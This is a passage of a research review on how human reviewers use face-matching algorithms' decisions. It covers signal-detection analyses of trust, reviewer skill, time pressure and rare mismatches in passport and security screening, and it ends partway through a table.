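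The table below shows this for a reviewer who has an unaided *d′* of 1.67, favors neither answer, and works with the 97.6 percent accurate algorithm. The calculation assumes that her errors are independent of the algorithm's.

| Criterion shift | Correct decisions overruled | Errors corrected | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignores the label) | 20.2% | 79.8% | 79.8% |
| 0.72 | 11.6% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
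| 2 | 3.3% | 43.4% | 95.4% |
| 4.45 (ideal) | 0.1% | 8.2% | 97.7% |
| Unlimited (copies the label) | 0% | 0% | 97.6% |

A shift of 0.72 reproduces the *d′* of 2.34 that participants reached in Experiment 1a. (Their accuracy was lower than 87.9 percent, probably because many of them leaned toward one answer.) At that setting, the label makes the reviewer miss some errors she would have caught alone, yet she still overrules more than a tenth of the correct decisions. The more weight she gives the label, the fewer correct decisions she overrules and the more errors she misses.

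The ideal reviewer misses 92 percent of the algorithm's errors, but if she gave the algorithm's label any less weight, the team's accuracy would fall. A reviewer's failure to catch an error is therefore weak evidence that she relies on the algorithm too much.

All-or-nothing reliance, in which a person sometimes copies the label without thinking and at other times ignores it, could also lead people to accept some of the aid's errors and overrule some of its correct decisions. Bartlett and McCarley point out that this would look like a criterion shift, because any strategy that tends toward agreement with the aid makes "same" answers more common after a "same" label.

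The results for individual labels in Experiment 1a suggest that reviewers gave the algorithm's label partial weight rather than tossing a coin whenever they disagreed with it. Coin tossing would halve a reviewer's unaided accuracy on wrongly labelled pairs. Relative to the changes in the control group, wrong labels lowered accuracy by about 11 points. For that to be half of their unaided accuracy, people would have had to get only about 22 percent of those pairs right without help, and even the hardest pairs in Experiment 3 averaged 45 percent. A criterion shift of 0.72 predicts a loss of 11.5 points after wrong labels and a gain of 8.6 after correct ones, close to the 11 and 9 in Carragher and Hancock's data. With so few wrongly labelled pairs, this agreement may be partly luck.

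If partial weight is the explanation, general advice to trust the algorithm more, or less, can reduce one kind of mistake only by increasing the other. Reducing both requires better judgment of the faces or information about which decisions are likely to be wrong. A similarity score should provide such information, and the ideal *d′* in Experiment 1a is 4.30 with a score, compared with 3.99 with a label alone.

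People seem to get little of the possible benefit from seeing how strong an aid's evidence is. In Bartlett and McCarley's first experiment, the aid showed the strength of its evidence with each answer and raised *d′* by 0.48. In their second, the aid gave only the answer and raised *d′* by 0.55. Showing scores also helped little in face matching, but Mueller and colleagues still recommend it. Participants who saw scores were cautious when a score was close to the threshold, while those who saw only the label missed more impostors.

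### Why better algorithms leave larger shortfalls

The ideal criterion shift depends on the algorithm's accuracy, *a*, and on the reviewer's unaided *d′*:

ideal shift = 2 × ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)) / *d′*

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For a reviewer with a *d′* of 1.67, the ideal shift is 2.7 when the algorithm is 90.5 percent accurate, 4.45 at 97.6 percent, and 8.3 at 99.9 percent. The ideal shift is also larger when the faces are harder to match. With the 97.6 percent accurate algorithm, it rises to 7.4 for a reviewer whose *d′* is only 1, because her own impression is less reliable.

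*Leaving money on the table* tested 127 participants on a signal detection task with and without an aid, varying both the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty. Aided performance was always below the ideal, and it fell furthest short when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. The paper's explanation is that people don't increase their dependence on an aid enough when the aid improves or their own task gets harder.

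This could also explain why people in Carragher and Hancock's experiments scored about 83 percent with algorithms of quite different accuracy. If a reviewer's shift stays at 0.72 while the algorithm's accuracy improves from 90.5 to 97.6 percent, her aided accuracy rises by only 1.4 points, about a fifth of the algorithm's improvement.

A team can come close to the ideal because its algorithm is poor. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley tested aids that were right 60, 85 or 96 percent of the time, and found that the two more reliable aids improved people's performance. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), a doctoral thesis, reports that people came closer to the ideal as aids got less reliable, but only because the ideal way to use a nearly useless aid is to ignore it. Carragher and Hancock's algorithm, for example, was 54.8 percent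 accurate, with a *d′* of 0.24. Weighting it optimally would raise a reviewer's *d′* only from 1.67 to 1.69, so their teams lost almost nothing by ignoring it.

An agency that measured its reviewers only by how close they came to the best possible combination could therefore conclude that they worked best with its worst software. It should also measure the final accuracy of the reviewers and software together.

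### Baggage screening and other kinds of decision

People also use automated aids suboptimally in tasks other than face matching. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* compared people's performance in a simulated security check with several of these statistical models and found this pattern. Bartlett and colleagues cite earlier reports of it in visual search, target detection, sensory discrimination and number estimation. McCarley, in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, describes a general tendency to disregard an imperfect aid's advice even when it could help.

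Most of these studies used artificial tasks and aids that the experimenters had invented. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) makes a much wider comparison. It is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, and provided 370 effect sizes. Like collaborative gain, it compares the combination with the better of the two alone. On average, the combination did worse by about a quarter of a standard deviation (Hedges' *g* of −0.23).

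According to MIT Sloan, the business school where Malone works, combinations did better on tasks that people do better than the AI when each works alone, and on tasks that involve creating content. Someone who writes with an AI can keep its good sentences and replace the bad ones, but a face-matching decision can't be divided this way.

The other condition, that people outperform the AI, is consistent with partial weighting. When the same reviewer, who is 79.8 percent accurate alone and whose criterion shifts by 0.72, works with a 70 percent accurate algorithm, the team reaches 82.4 percent, which is better than either partner alone. The modest weight she gives the label is about right for such a weak algorithm. With a 97.6 percent accurate algorithm, the same behaviour leaves the team almost 10 points below the algorithm alone.

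This reviewer and the algorithm can be more accurate together than either is alone only if the algorithm's accuracy is between about 57 and 85 percent. Below that range, the algorithm's errors make the team less accurate than she is alone, and above it, her errors make the team less accurate than the algorithm alone. The upper limit would be higher for a more accurate reviewer, or for one who gave a good algorithm more weight. But the median algorithm in NIST's kiosk comparison is about 93 percent accurate, well above 85 percent.

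The meta-analysis averages over very different tasks, so it can't show how large the loss is for face matching. Because its search ended in June 2023, it provides little evidence about newer AI systems. Face-matching algorithms have improved since then, while there is no reason to think that people's unaided ability has, which makes it harder for the two together to outperform the better of them alone.

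## Which reviewers gain most from the algorithm

If some people use an algorithm's decisions much better than others, an agency could recruit them or teach its staff to work the same way. Carragher and colleagues looked for such people in 2024, first by examining trust.

They first went back to 101 people from Carragher and Hancock's Experiments 1a and 1b, who had worked with a 97.6 percent accurate algorithm. After the task, these people had answered questions about computers and themselves, but nobody had yet analysed the answers. Fifty said they would prefer a computer's help to a person's if they did the task again. These 50 had gained 12.9 percentage points with the algorithm's help, while the 51 who preferred a person had gained 5.6. The 72 who thought the computer was probably better than they were had gained 10.2 points, compared with 6.6 for the rest.

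These answers came after the task, so the task may have shaped them. Someone who had gone along with the computer on 84 pairs might well say afterwards that they liked its help. Carragher and colleagues therefore ran a new experiment and asked about trust before the task.

### Trust and self-confidence

In the new experiment, 160 adults in the United States took the short Glasgow Face Matching Test 2. They judged 40 pairs alone and 40 with a simulated algorithm. The neural network behind the algorithm had made two real errors on the 80 pairs, and the researchers added two more in the same way as in 2022. Each participant saw two of the four errors, one on a match pair and one on a mismatch pair, so the algorithm was 95 percent accurate, and participants knew this figure.

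Before the aided half, participants saw three examples of the algorithm's decisions, two right and one wrong. They then rated their confidence in their own face matching and their trust in the system, each from 0 to 10. Relative trust is the trust rating minus the confidence rating. On average, participants rated their trust in the system at 7.5 and their confidence in themselves at 5.9.

Participants' average accuracy rose from 82.2 percent alone to 91.3 percent with the algorithm. This was about 71 percent of the improvement they would have got by copying all of the algorithm's decisions, compared with 36 to 50 percent in the 2022 experiments. The share may have been higher partly because the test was easier than Carragher and colleagues had intended. The examples may also have shown people what the algorithm could do, or attitudes to computers may have changed. In 2021 half of the participants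 preferred a computer's help to a person's, and in early 2023 79 percent did.

People who are already good have fewer mistakes left to remove, so Carragher and colleagues measured improvement as a share of the mistakes each person made alone. Going from 26 correct answers out of 40 to 33 counts as a 50 percent improvement, and so does going from 36 to 38. Relative trust had a correlation of 0.32 with this measure, a moderate relationship that leaves about 90 percent of the variation between people unexplained. The correlations for trust alone (0.18) and self-confidence alone (−0.17) were weaker.

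Relative trust had almost no correlation with unaided accuracy (−0.06), so lower starting ability doesn't explain why trusting people gained more. Self-confidence was also only weakly correlated with unaided accuracy. The correlation was 0.12 when people rated their confidence before the task and 0.09 when they rated it after judging 40 pairs, and neither was significant. A reviewer who overrules the algorithm because she is generally confident about faces is therefore relying on a very weak indicator of her ability.

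Trusting the algorithm helped here because it was usually right. If it had been right only slightly more than half the time, the same trust would have led people to accept many errors. An agency that recruited reviewers for their trust in algorithms would get people who work well with an accurate one, but they might be slow to notice if it became less accurate.

### Why trusting reviewers still fell short

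Carragher and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted the system to help them. The 130 who said yes improved by a median of 10 percentage points, and the 30 who said no improved by 6.25. Both groups scored significantly below the algorithm's 95 percent.

The next table shows what each group did with the algorithm's decisions. The last two rows are estimates calculated from the published averages and test statistics.

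| | Trusted the system | Did not trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Error pairs judged correctly with no label (out of 2) | 1.55 | 1.57 |
| Errors corrected when the wrong label was shown (out of 2) | 1.06 | 1.33 |
| Correct decisions overruled (out of 38) | about 2.4 | about 3.5 |
| Aided accuracy | about 91.7% | about 89.5% |

The trusting group corrected about one error each, so they could have overruled about one correct decision each and still equalled the algorithm. They overruled more than twice as many. The people who didn't trust the system caught more of its errors, but they also overruled more of its correct decisions and ended up with a lower score. (The difference in errors corrected was only just significant, with *p* = 0.044, and Carragher and colleagues had not planned that comparison.)

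Trusting the algorithm more would have brought either group closer to its 95 percent accuracy, but trust alone can't raise anyone's accuracy above that. Across the whole sample, people corrected about 56 percent of the algorithm's errors and overruled about 7 percent of its correct decisions. They were about eight times as likely to overrule a wrong decision as a right one. To match the algorithm's accuracy, they needed to be 19 times as likely.

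Before the aided half, participants predicted how accurate they would be with the algorithm's help, and the average prediction was 81.5 percent. Of the 160 participants, 127 predicted a score below 95 percent, 21 predicted exactly 95, and only 12 expected to do better than the algorithm.

Carragher and colleagues suggest that people may have known they would overrule correct decisions. That is possible, but people also underestimated their own accuracy and the system's. They thought they had scored 64 percent alone when they had scored 82, and on average they estimated the system's accuracy at 88 percent although they knew the stated figure was 95. The low predictions may reflect general pessimism about a task that feels hard more than any plan to overrule the computer.

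### The people who beat the algorithm

Nearly half the participants did at least as well as the algorithm. With 40 pairs and two errors, there are only a few ways to reach each of the top scores.

| Aided accuracy | People | How they got there | Average unaided accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 95% | 86 | Overruled more correct decisions than wrong ones | 79.2% |
| 95% | 37 | 8 copied every decision, 21 corrected one error and overruled one correct decision, 8 corrected both errors and overruled two correct decisions | 85.1% |
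| 97.5% | 22 | Corrected one more error than the number of correct decisions they overruled | 86.4% |
| 100% | 15 | Corrected both errors and overruled nothing else | 86.2% |

Thirty-seven people, or 23 percent, beat the algorithm, and 15 of them made no mistakes. Those who equalled or beat it were, on average, about 6.5 points more accurate on their own than those who fell short, but those who beat it were hardly better on their own than those who only equalled it. Relative trust was also correlated with aided accuracy, at 0.29.

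Carragher and colleagues infer that the people who score best are both good with faces and trusting. A calculation shows why both might be needed. It makes the same assumptions as the earlier calculation of criterion shifts, except that the algorithm is 95 percent accurate. "Little weight" means a criterion shift of 0.72, and "more weight" means a shift of 2.

| Reviewer's unaided accuracy | Little weight on the label | More weight on the label |
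|---|---|---|
| 80% | 87.5% | 94.1% |
| 90% | 94.3% | 97.0% |

Only the skilled reviewer who gives the label more weight does better than the algorithm. The skilled reviewer who gives it little weight overrules too many correct decisions. The less skilled reviewer who gives it more weight still overrules some correct decisions and doesn't catch enough errors to make up for them.

Luck alone does not explain the 15 perfect scores; people differed in how well they used the algorithm. If all 160 people had corrected errors and overruled correct decisions at the sample's average rates, we would expect three or four perfect scores and about 18 people to beat the algorithm. Instead, 15 people had perfect scores and 37 beat the algorithm.

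It is much harder to tell which individuals were good at reviewing the algorithm's decisions. A reviewer who corrects 56 percent of the algorithm's errors and overrules 2.9 percent of its correct decisions is, in the long run, exactly as accurate as the algorithm. On a test like this one, she would still beat the algorithm about 37 percent of the time and get every pair right about one time in ten. A perfect score is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer could repeat it. Three participants had perfect scores on the first 40 pairs, which they judged without help, and all three made mistakes on the 40 pairs they judged with help.

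Two errors per person are too few to measure skill at catching errors. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of errors will correct both 64 percent of the time, but one who catches half will still do so 25 percent of the time. Showing each person 40 errors would distinguish these reviewers much better. Unless the agency planted errors, each person would need to review about 800 pairs with a 95 percent accurate algorithm, or 40,000 with a 99.9 percent accurate one.

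The conditions were also favourable, because the faces were easier to match than in the 2022 experiments and the algorithm was less accurate than the leading ones. Carragher and colleagues say that a state-of-the-art algorithm and a much harder test are needed to show how many people can improve on the algorithm under realistic conditions.

### Why skilled reviewers don't gain more

In Carragher and Hancock's Experiment 1a, people who were better at matching faces unaided did not tend to gain more from seeing the algorithm's decisions. The correlation between each person's unaided sensitivity (*d′*) and the change in it with the algorithm was −0.11 and not significant. With 53 people, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.37 and 0.17, so a strong positive relationship is unlikely.

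This is consistent with the better unaided accuracy of the high scorers in 2024. A person's final score is her unaided score plus her gain. If everyone gains about the same amount, the gain is unrelated to ability, and the people who started ahead still finish ahead.

Reviewers would produce exactly this result if they gave the label a fixed weight. Under the same assumptions as before, the table shows three reviewers whose criterion shifts by 0.72 depending on the label from an algorithm that is 97.6 percent accurate.

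| Unaided *d′* | Aided *d′* | Unaided accuracy | Aided accuracy | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.68 | 69.1% | 79.9% | 10.8 points |
| 1.67 | 2.34 | 79.8% | 87.9% | 8.1 points |
| 2.50 | 3.16 | 89.4% | 94.3% | 4.9 points |

All three reviewers gain about 0.67 in *d′*. In percentage points, the weakest gains more than twice as much as the strongest, because the strongest has fewer mistakes to correct. The strongest still finishes 14 points ahead of the weakest.

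The 2024 results, which use accuracy rather than *d′*, fit this pattern. Unaided accuracy correlated at 0.37 with aided accuracy, but at −0.73 with the gain in percentage points. Part of the negative correlation is regression to the mean, because luck alone moves a typical person's score on 40 pairs by about six points.

An agency that wants accurate final decisions should therefore prefer skilled reviewers, even though they will appear to benefit least from the software. If it judged reviewers by how much the algorithm improved their scores, it would reward those who were worst at matching faces.

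### Passport officers and trained examiners

All these participants were members of the public. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) tested 49 officers at the Sydney Passport Office, without any algorithm, and found that they were no better at matching faces than the public, even though they do it for a living.

In one test, students came to the officers' desks, and each officer had ten seconds to decide whether the photograph on a laptop showed the student standing there. The officers accepted 14 percent of the false photographs and rejected 6 percent of the genuine ones. Real fraud would be harder to catch, because the genuine photographs in the test were only a few days old and the researchers had to choose each lookalike from a small and varied group of students.

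Two years later, 27 officers and 38 students compared pairs of photographs on a screen. The officers took much longer to answer but were no more accurate overall. On the original Glasgow Face Matching Test, officers averaged 79.2 percent, compared with 81.3 percent for the general population.

Individual officers' accuracy ranged from 57 to 95 percent, and length of service did not predict accuracy in any of the three tests. The officers had served for more than eight years on average, and some for over twenty. White, Kemp and colleagues point out that officers rarely find out whether a decision was right, so they have little chance to learn from their mistakes.

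White and colleagues' 2015 study of database searches comes closest to testing professionals working with an algorithm. Participants saw a face together with the eight most similar faces from more than a million passport photographs, and had to pick out the same person or answer that the person was not there. The seven facial examiners were right 69.1 percent of the time, compared with 48.1 percent for the 24 passport officers, who used the software daily, and 47.6 percent for the 48 untrained people.

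Searching a list is a different task from reviewing a one-to-one decision. The software selects the eight most similar faces out of a million, so the reviewer has to compare several lookalikes at once. She gets no "same" or "different" decision to follow or overrule, and the researchers shuffled the faces so that their order gave no clue. The person being searched for was absent from half of the lists, so always answering "not there" would have scored 50 percent, slightly more than the officers scored. The study shows how hard it is to judge faces that an algorithm rates as similar, but not how professionals respond to an algorithm's decision.

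The examiners did better because they chose the wrong face less often, though they overlooked the right one about as often as everyone else. White and colleagues suggest that their expertise may lie in noticing differences between faces. In one-to-one matching, that would help most with false matches, the errors reviewers have most scope to correct. But there were only seven examiners, and they may have been unusually good before they were trained.

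### Recent tests of skilled people

In *A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage for Masked Face*, Noyes (2025) reports that 61 examiners and 39 professional teams did better than control participants at matching masked faces to bare ones. In *Individuals who are 'super recognisers' show superior performance on independent measures*, Stantić, Pounder and colleagues (2025) found that 32 super-recognisers, people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces, were better than typical people at both matching and remembering faces.

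In the research by Dobolyi and colleagues, more skilled people agreed with algorithms more often, which may be partly because of where they look. According to UNSW (2025), an eye-tracking study of 37 super-recognisers found that they look at the parts of a face that best distinguish one person from another. Biometric Update's *Human super recognizers teach AI how to recognize faces in new study* adds that the researchers gave nine neural networks only what the participants had looked at, and the networks matched faces more accurately with what super-recognisers had seen than with what average people had seen.

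None of these studies appears to have shown people an algorithm's decision before they answered. Ramon and Vowels (2026) write in *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement* that super-recognisers' performance with an algorithm's assistance "remains largely uninvestigated". No test published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have examined passport officers or facial examiners reviewing an algorithm's one-to-one decisions, or training in how to use those decisions, although agencies may have run unpublished tests.

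Without such a test, we can only estimate how accurate a professional would have to be to match the algorithm with its help. If the algorithm is 97.6 percent accurate and the reviewer gives its label as little weight as the participants in Experiment 1a seem to have done, the reviewer would need to be about 95 percent accurate alone. Only the very best of the passport officers reached that level. An officer who had learned to give the label more weight would need less skill.

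### Choosing reviewers and training them

White, Kemp and colleagues argued that agencies should focus more on choosing people who are good at face matching than on training. Nearly all of the officers they studied had taken a short course on dividing the face into parts and comparing each one, yet the officers did no better than students. Training that tells people whether each answer was right looks more promising, but the improvements are modest. By contrast, differences between people are large and stay much the same when researchers repeat a test. Because of the study, the Australian Passport Office now gives job applicants face matching tests, according to the University of Aberdeen's *Passport study reveals vulnerability in photo-ID security checks*.

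The choice of test matters. Among 28 of the Sydney officers, those who scored higher on the Glasgow test tended to be better at catching false photographs of the students at their desks (r = 0.43). Scores had no significant correlation with accepting genuine photographs, perhaps because nearly everyone did well on those.

Ramon and Vowels tested selection on a larger scale in the Berlin police, where 270 officers completed three laboratory tests and five tests based on real police material. The 68 who qualified as super-recognisers in the laboratory did better as a group on all five police tests, but the laboratory tests were not very good at predicting which individuals would excel at the police tests. Ramon and Vowels therefore recommend testing people on material from the job they will do. The officers' task in the police tests was to search without an algorithm's help.

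The equivalent test for someone who will review an algorithm's decisions would show the candidate those decisions, with many planted errors among them. A test of unaided face matching can't measure how many correct decisions a candidate will overrule. In these experiments, overruling correct decisions did more to keep reviewers' scores below the algorithm's than missing errors did.

Training could also address the habit of overruling the algorithm. After the aided half of the 2024 experiment, 14 of the 30 people who had not trusted the system said that it had helped them, although nobody had told them which of their answers were right. Feedback on their answers would show reviewers how often they had been wrong to overrule the algorithm. Nobody seems to have tested, in face matching, whether this would make them overrule it more selectively or only less often.

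## Time pressure and rare mismatches

Most of the experiments described so far gave people unlimited time and used equal numbers of match and mismatch pairs. At a busy checkpoint, officers have a queue to clear, and nearly everyone in it is carrying their own passport. Time pressure and rare mismatches both affect how people use an algorithm's decision, but researchers have mostly studied them separately.

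### Two, five or ten seconds

People match faces less accurately after a brief look. Hua and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people judged about 60 percent of pairs correctly when they saw them for a fifth of a second, and nearly 90 percent when they had two seconds or no time limit. In other experiments, accuracy was lower at two seconds than at eight or ten. Without a limit, people usually answer within five or six seconds.

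Hua and colleagues tested whether time pressure also makes people rely more on an algorithm. Their 129 participants judged 26 pairs of faces at each of three viewing times (two, five and ten seconds). They could take as long as they liked to give a first answer, on a six-point scale from "definitely same" to "definitely different". They then saw a simulated algorithm's decision and gave a final answer. They knew that the algorithm was right on 92.3 percent of pairs.

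Overall, accuracy rose from 65.3 percent to 78.9 percent. The first-answer figures for each speed below are calculated from the published averages.

| Viewing time | First answer | Final answer | Gain | Share of the gain from copying every decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 14.8 points | 50% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 13.8 points | 51% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 12.2 points | 49% |

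The gain was significantly larger at two seconds than at ten, but final accuracy was at least 12 points below the algorithm's at every speed.

People also switched between "same" and "different" more often when hurried, on 17.7 percent of pairs at two seconds and 14.8 percent at ten. Hua and colleagues describe this as greater reliance on the algorithm, but they acknowledge that hurried people had more wrong answers to change. That appears to explain most of the difference, because at every speed people made about half of the improvement available to them (last column of the table), which is what they would have achieved by tossing a coin whenever they disagreed with the algorithm.

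Time pressure may reduce accuracy mainly on mismatch pairs. *The Effects of Making Independent Judgements and Time Pressure on Human Use* (2023), an honours thesis at the University of Adelaide, reports an experiment with 56 people and the same three viewing times. Time pressure had no significant effect on overall accuracy, but people were significantly worse at spotting mismatches when they had less time. The thesis also cites a 2016 experiment, without an algorithm, in which extra time improved accuracy on mismatch pairs but not on match pairs.

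### When the algorithm was wrong

In the study by Hua and colleagues, participants saw two wrong decisions at each speed, one on a match pair and one on a mismatch pair. Their final answers on these pairs were less accurate than their first ones. Across all three speeds, they changed a right answer to a wrong one in 138 of 774 cases, and the published figures imply that accuracy fell from roughly 45 percent to 27 percent.

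People abandoned right answers almost as readily as wrong ones. They switched to the algorithm's answer about 40 percent of the time when they had been right and it was wrong, and between 43 and 53 percent of the time when they had been wrong and it was right. In their final answers they overruled about 27 percent of the algorithm's wrong decisions and about 17 percent of its right ones, so they were only about 1.6 times as likely to overrule a wrong decision as a right one. To match an algorithm that was 92.3 percent accurate, they needed to be 12 times as likely.

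Hua and colleagues predicted that hurried people would accept more of the algorithm's errors. Accuracy on the wrongly labelled pairs fell by 44 percent of its starting value at two seconds, 45 percent at five and 31 percent at ten. The smaller fall at ten seconds fits the prediction, but the differences between speeds were not significant (*p* = 0.29).

Each participant saw only two of the algorithm's errors at each speed, which is too few to settle the question. The errors could mislead only people who had first answered correctly, and there were little more than 100 such answers at each speed. All the errors came from the same six pairs of faces. At each speed, researchers would need about 260 pairs to show each person 20 errors without making the algorithm less accurate.

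Reviewers could miss more errors when rushed, even if they don't become more deferential, because someone who has barely seen the faces has less reason to doubt a wrong decision. Accuracy on the wrongly labelled pairs, averaged over first and final answers, was lower when people had less time to look.

### Guesses and confident answers

People changed their answers most when they had been guessing. Hua and colleagues report switches to the algorithm's answer as a percentage of all pairs, including pairs where people already agreed with it. This makes people look much more stubborn than they were.

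The number of wrong first answers at each confidence level gives a better estimate. For example, people guessed 2,586 times and were wrong about 1,109 times. At most 146 of those wrong guesses were on pairs the algorithm also got wrong, so people who were guessing disagreed with a correct decision by the algorithm between 963 and 1,109 times. They switched to the algorithm's answer 705 times. The table gives the results at all three confidence levels for pairs the algorithm got right.

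| First answer | Switched, out of all pairs | Switched, out of disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| "Guess" | 30% | 64–73% |
| "Probably" | 16% | 40–49% |
| "Definitely" | 7% | 24–31% |

It makes sense to defer to the algorithm more often after a guess, because confident answers were more accurate. First answers were right 57 percent of the time when people were guessing and 74 percent when they answered "definitely". But people also deferred more often after a guess when the algorithm was wrong. They switched to its answer on 33 percent of the wrongly labelled pairs they had guessed about and 7 percent of those they had felt sure about.

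Confidence was still a poor reason to overrule the algorithm. When people had answered "definitely" and the algorithm disagreed, they were right at most 20 percent of the time. This upper limit assumes that they were right whenever they felt sure about a wrongly labelled pair, which is very unlikely. A reviewer who overruled the algorithm only when she felt sure would have introduced at least four errors for every one she corrected.

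Seeing the algorithm's decision also made people more confident, and the share of "definitely" answers rose from 34 to 44 percent. Even these most confident final answers were less accurate than the algorithm, with 87 percent correct.

Doubt about a particular pair may affect reliance on the algorithm more than a general belief that the task is hard. In *The Effect of Perceived Task Difficulty on Reliance*, a 2023 student thesis, the researcher led some of the 48 participants to expect an easy face matching test and the others a hard one. Both groups took the same test, and their reliance on the algorithm did not differ significantly, though an experiment this small could have missed a moderate difference.

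### Answering before seeing the algorithm's decision

In what Tejeda (2022) calls a sequential arrangement, a person answers first and can revise the answer after seeing an algorithm's advice, so researchers can see every change. In a concurrent arrangement, the advice is on the screen from the start. Carragher and Hancock used the concurrent arrangement and collected unaided answers on different pairs of faces, so they couldn't tell which answers the algorithm had changed.

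In the experiment by Hua and colleagues, the faces were no longer on the screen when people gave their final answers, so someone who disagreed with the algorithm could not look again for a scar or a differently shaped ear. An officer at a desk can look again, but the experiment can't show whether this is more likely to help her find the algorithm's error or to persuade her that a wrong decision was right.

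The experiment also can't show whether hurried people stop looking properly at the faces when they already have an algorithm's decision, because participants had to judge each pair before they saw the decision. Hua and colleagues cite a study in which people searching medical X-rays with an automated aid searched less when they were short of time. Officers who see "same" on the screen as the traveller walks up could also look less carefully when rushed, so the experiment may understate how much haste increases reliance on the algorithm.

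An agency could require its officers to answer before seeing the algorithm's decision. The Adelaide thesis predicted that people who had already committed to an answer would be less willing to change it, and so would accept fewer of the algorithm's errors but also gain less from its correct decisions.

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, have since tested several ways of delaying the algorithm's advice. In two of their three experiments, people saw the algorithm's decision or similarity score only if they asked for it. In the third, they saw the decision only when it contradicted their first answer. Delayed, selective advice made people less likely to accept wrong decisions but more likely to disregard correct ones. Their overall accuracy did not differ significantly from that of people who saw the advice from the start.

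Giving the algorithm's label less weight involves the same trade-off. Answering first might suit an agency that cares far more about catching false matches than about delaying genuine travellers, but there is no evidence that it helps officers tell right decisions from wrong ones.

### Why people miss rare mismatches

When nearly every pair is a match, answering "same" in doubtful cases gives more right answers. A reviewer who learns this will answer "same" more readily and miss more mismatches.

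Signal detection theory gives the criterion that makes accuracy as high as possible for a reviewer without an algorithm:

best criterion = −ln(number of match pairs per mismatch pair) / *d′*

The best criterion is 0 when match and mismatch pairs are equally common. It is −1.32, which strongly favors answering "same", when there are nine match pairs for every mismatch pair and *d′* is 1.67. The table shows the share of impostors that reviewers would accept if they used the best criterion. The second and third rows use the accuracy of people's first answers at ten and two seconds in the time pressure experiment, and assume that those people favored neither answer.

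| Accuracy on a test with half mismatches | Impostors accepted when half of pairs are mismatches | When 10% are | When 1% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 68% | 97% |
| 68% (ten seconds) | 32% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 63% (two seconds) | 37% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The less a reviewer can tell from the faces, the more she should rely on the fact that most people are genuine, if her only aim is to be right as often as possible. If 1 percent of cases are mismatches, she can be right 99 percent of the time by accepting everyone without looking. A rushed reviewer can tell less from the faces, so time pressure and rare mismatches make each other's effects worse.

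For border agencies, missing an impostor is worse than delaying a genuine traveller. If it is nine times as bad and there are nine genuine travellers for every impostor, the two cancel out and the best criterion is 0 again. If only one traveller in 100 is an impostor, missing one would have to be 99 times as bad for the best criterion to be 0. Real officers know that missing an impostor is serious, and Mueller and colleagues suggest that this could make them less biased than people in an experiment with nothing at stake.

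People shift their criterion in this direction, but usually not as far as the formula recommends. Mueller and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by Papesh and Goldinger, without an algorithm, in which people missed a quarter of mismatches when 50 percent of pairs were mismatches, but nearly half when only 10 percent were. Professionals have shown the same effect. *You shall not pass*, a 2020 study of fake identity documents, found that people made more errors on whichever kind of pair was rarer, even when the rare pairs were matches. This suggests that people's expectations contribute to the errors, not just the difficulty of spotting a mismatch. The same study suggests that under 1 percent of passengers present a fake document, though the exact figure is unknown.

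Kokje and colleagues point to two experiments that found no significant difference in accuracy when mismatches were rare. They note that people in those experiments received no feedback, whereas Papesh and Goldinger told participants whether their answers were right. Feedback would quickly teach people how rare mismatches were, which might explain the different results.

### Rare mismatches and an algorithm that made no errors

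Mueller and colleagues combined rare mismatches with the real output of an accurate algorithm. Participants in London judged 160 pairs of male faces whose ethnic mix reflected the city's population. Only 16 pairs (10 percent) were mismatches, and participants knew roughly how rare mismatches would be. They also knew that the algorithm had been more than 99.9 percent accurate on earlier pairs.

The algorithm was 100 percent accurate on these 160 pairs in both experiments that used it. In one, the only algorithm output that 54 people saw was its similarity scores, rescaled so that the threshold was 0.5. In the other, 56 people saw only "match" or "mismatch" as the output. Everyone judged each pair first without the algorithm's output and then again with it, and this time the faces were visible during the second judgment.

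The algorithm's help raised sensitivity by about the same amount in both experiments. All its decisions were correct, so participants could have got every pair right by copying it, but none of the 110 did. The impostors they missed were ones it had identified as mismatches. Because the algorithm never accepted an impostor, the study can't show whether people would catch such an error.

People who saw only labels were clearly leaning more strongly toward "match" within the first 40 pairs, and this tendency levelled off about halfway through. It also appeared in their first answers, which they gave before seeing the decision for that pair. After dozens of "match" decisions, they seem to have expected another one. So even if officers answer before seeing the algorithm's decision, its earlier decisions can still influence their answers.

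However, the labels may not have strengthened this leaning. Another 111 people judged the same pairs without an algorithm, and their leaning toward "match" did not differ significantly from that in the first answers of people who saw labels. The people who saw scores leaned significantly less toward "match". So the scores may have reduced a bias that rare mismatches produce even without an algorithm.

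Mueller and colleagues measured how far each answer moved on the six-point scale, as a share of the furthest it could have moved. When people saw scores, they moved further toward the algorithm's answer on pairs scored far from the threshold than on pairs scored close to it. The correlation between the score and the change was 0.68 for match pairs and 0.63 for mismatch pairs. When people saw only labels, the correlations were close to zero, so they became as confident about the algorithm's doubtful decisions as about its clear ones.

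This supports their recommendation to show users the score, but every score in the study accompanied a correct result. Whether people would also be appropriately cautious when the algorithm is wrong remains untested under these conditions.

### Rare mismatches and an algorithm that made errors

Kokje and colleagues (2026) directly compared different mismatch rates, using an algorithm that did make errors. Each of their 78 participants judged three blocks of 40 pairs without being told how many mismatches to expect. The algorithm was wrong on three pairs in every block, making it 92.5 percent accurate. The fourth column of the table shows how well someone would do by answering "match" every time.

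| Mismatch pairs in the block | Wrong decisions on match pairs | Wrong decisions on mismatch pairs | Accuracy of always answering "match" | People who beat the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (50%) | 1 | 2 | 50% | 13 |
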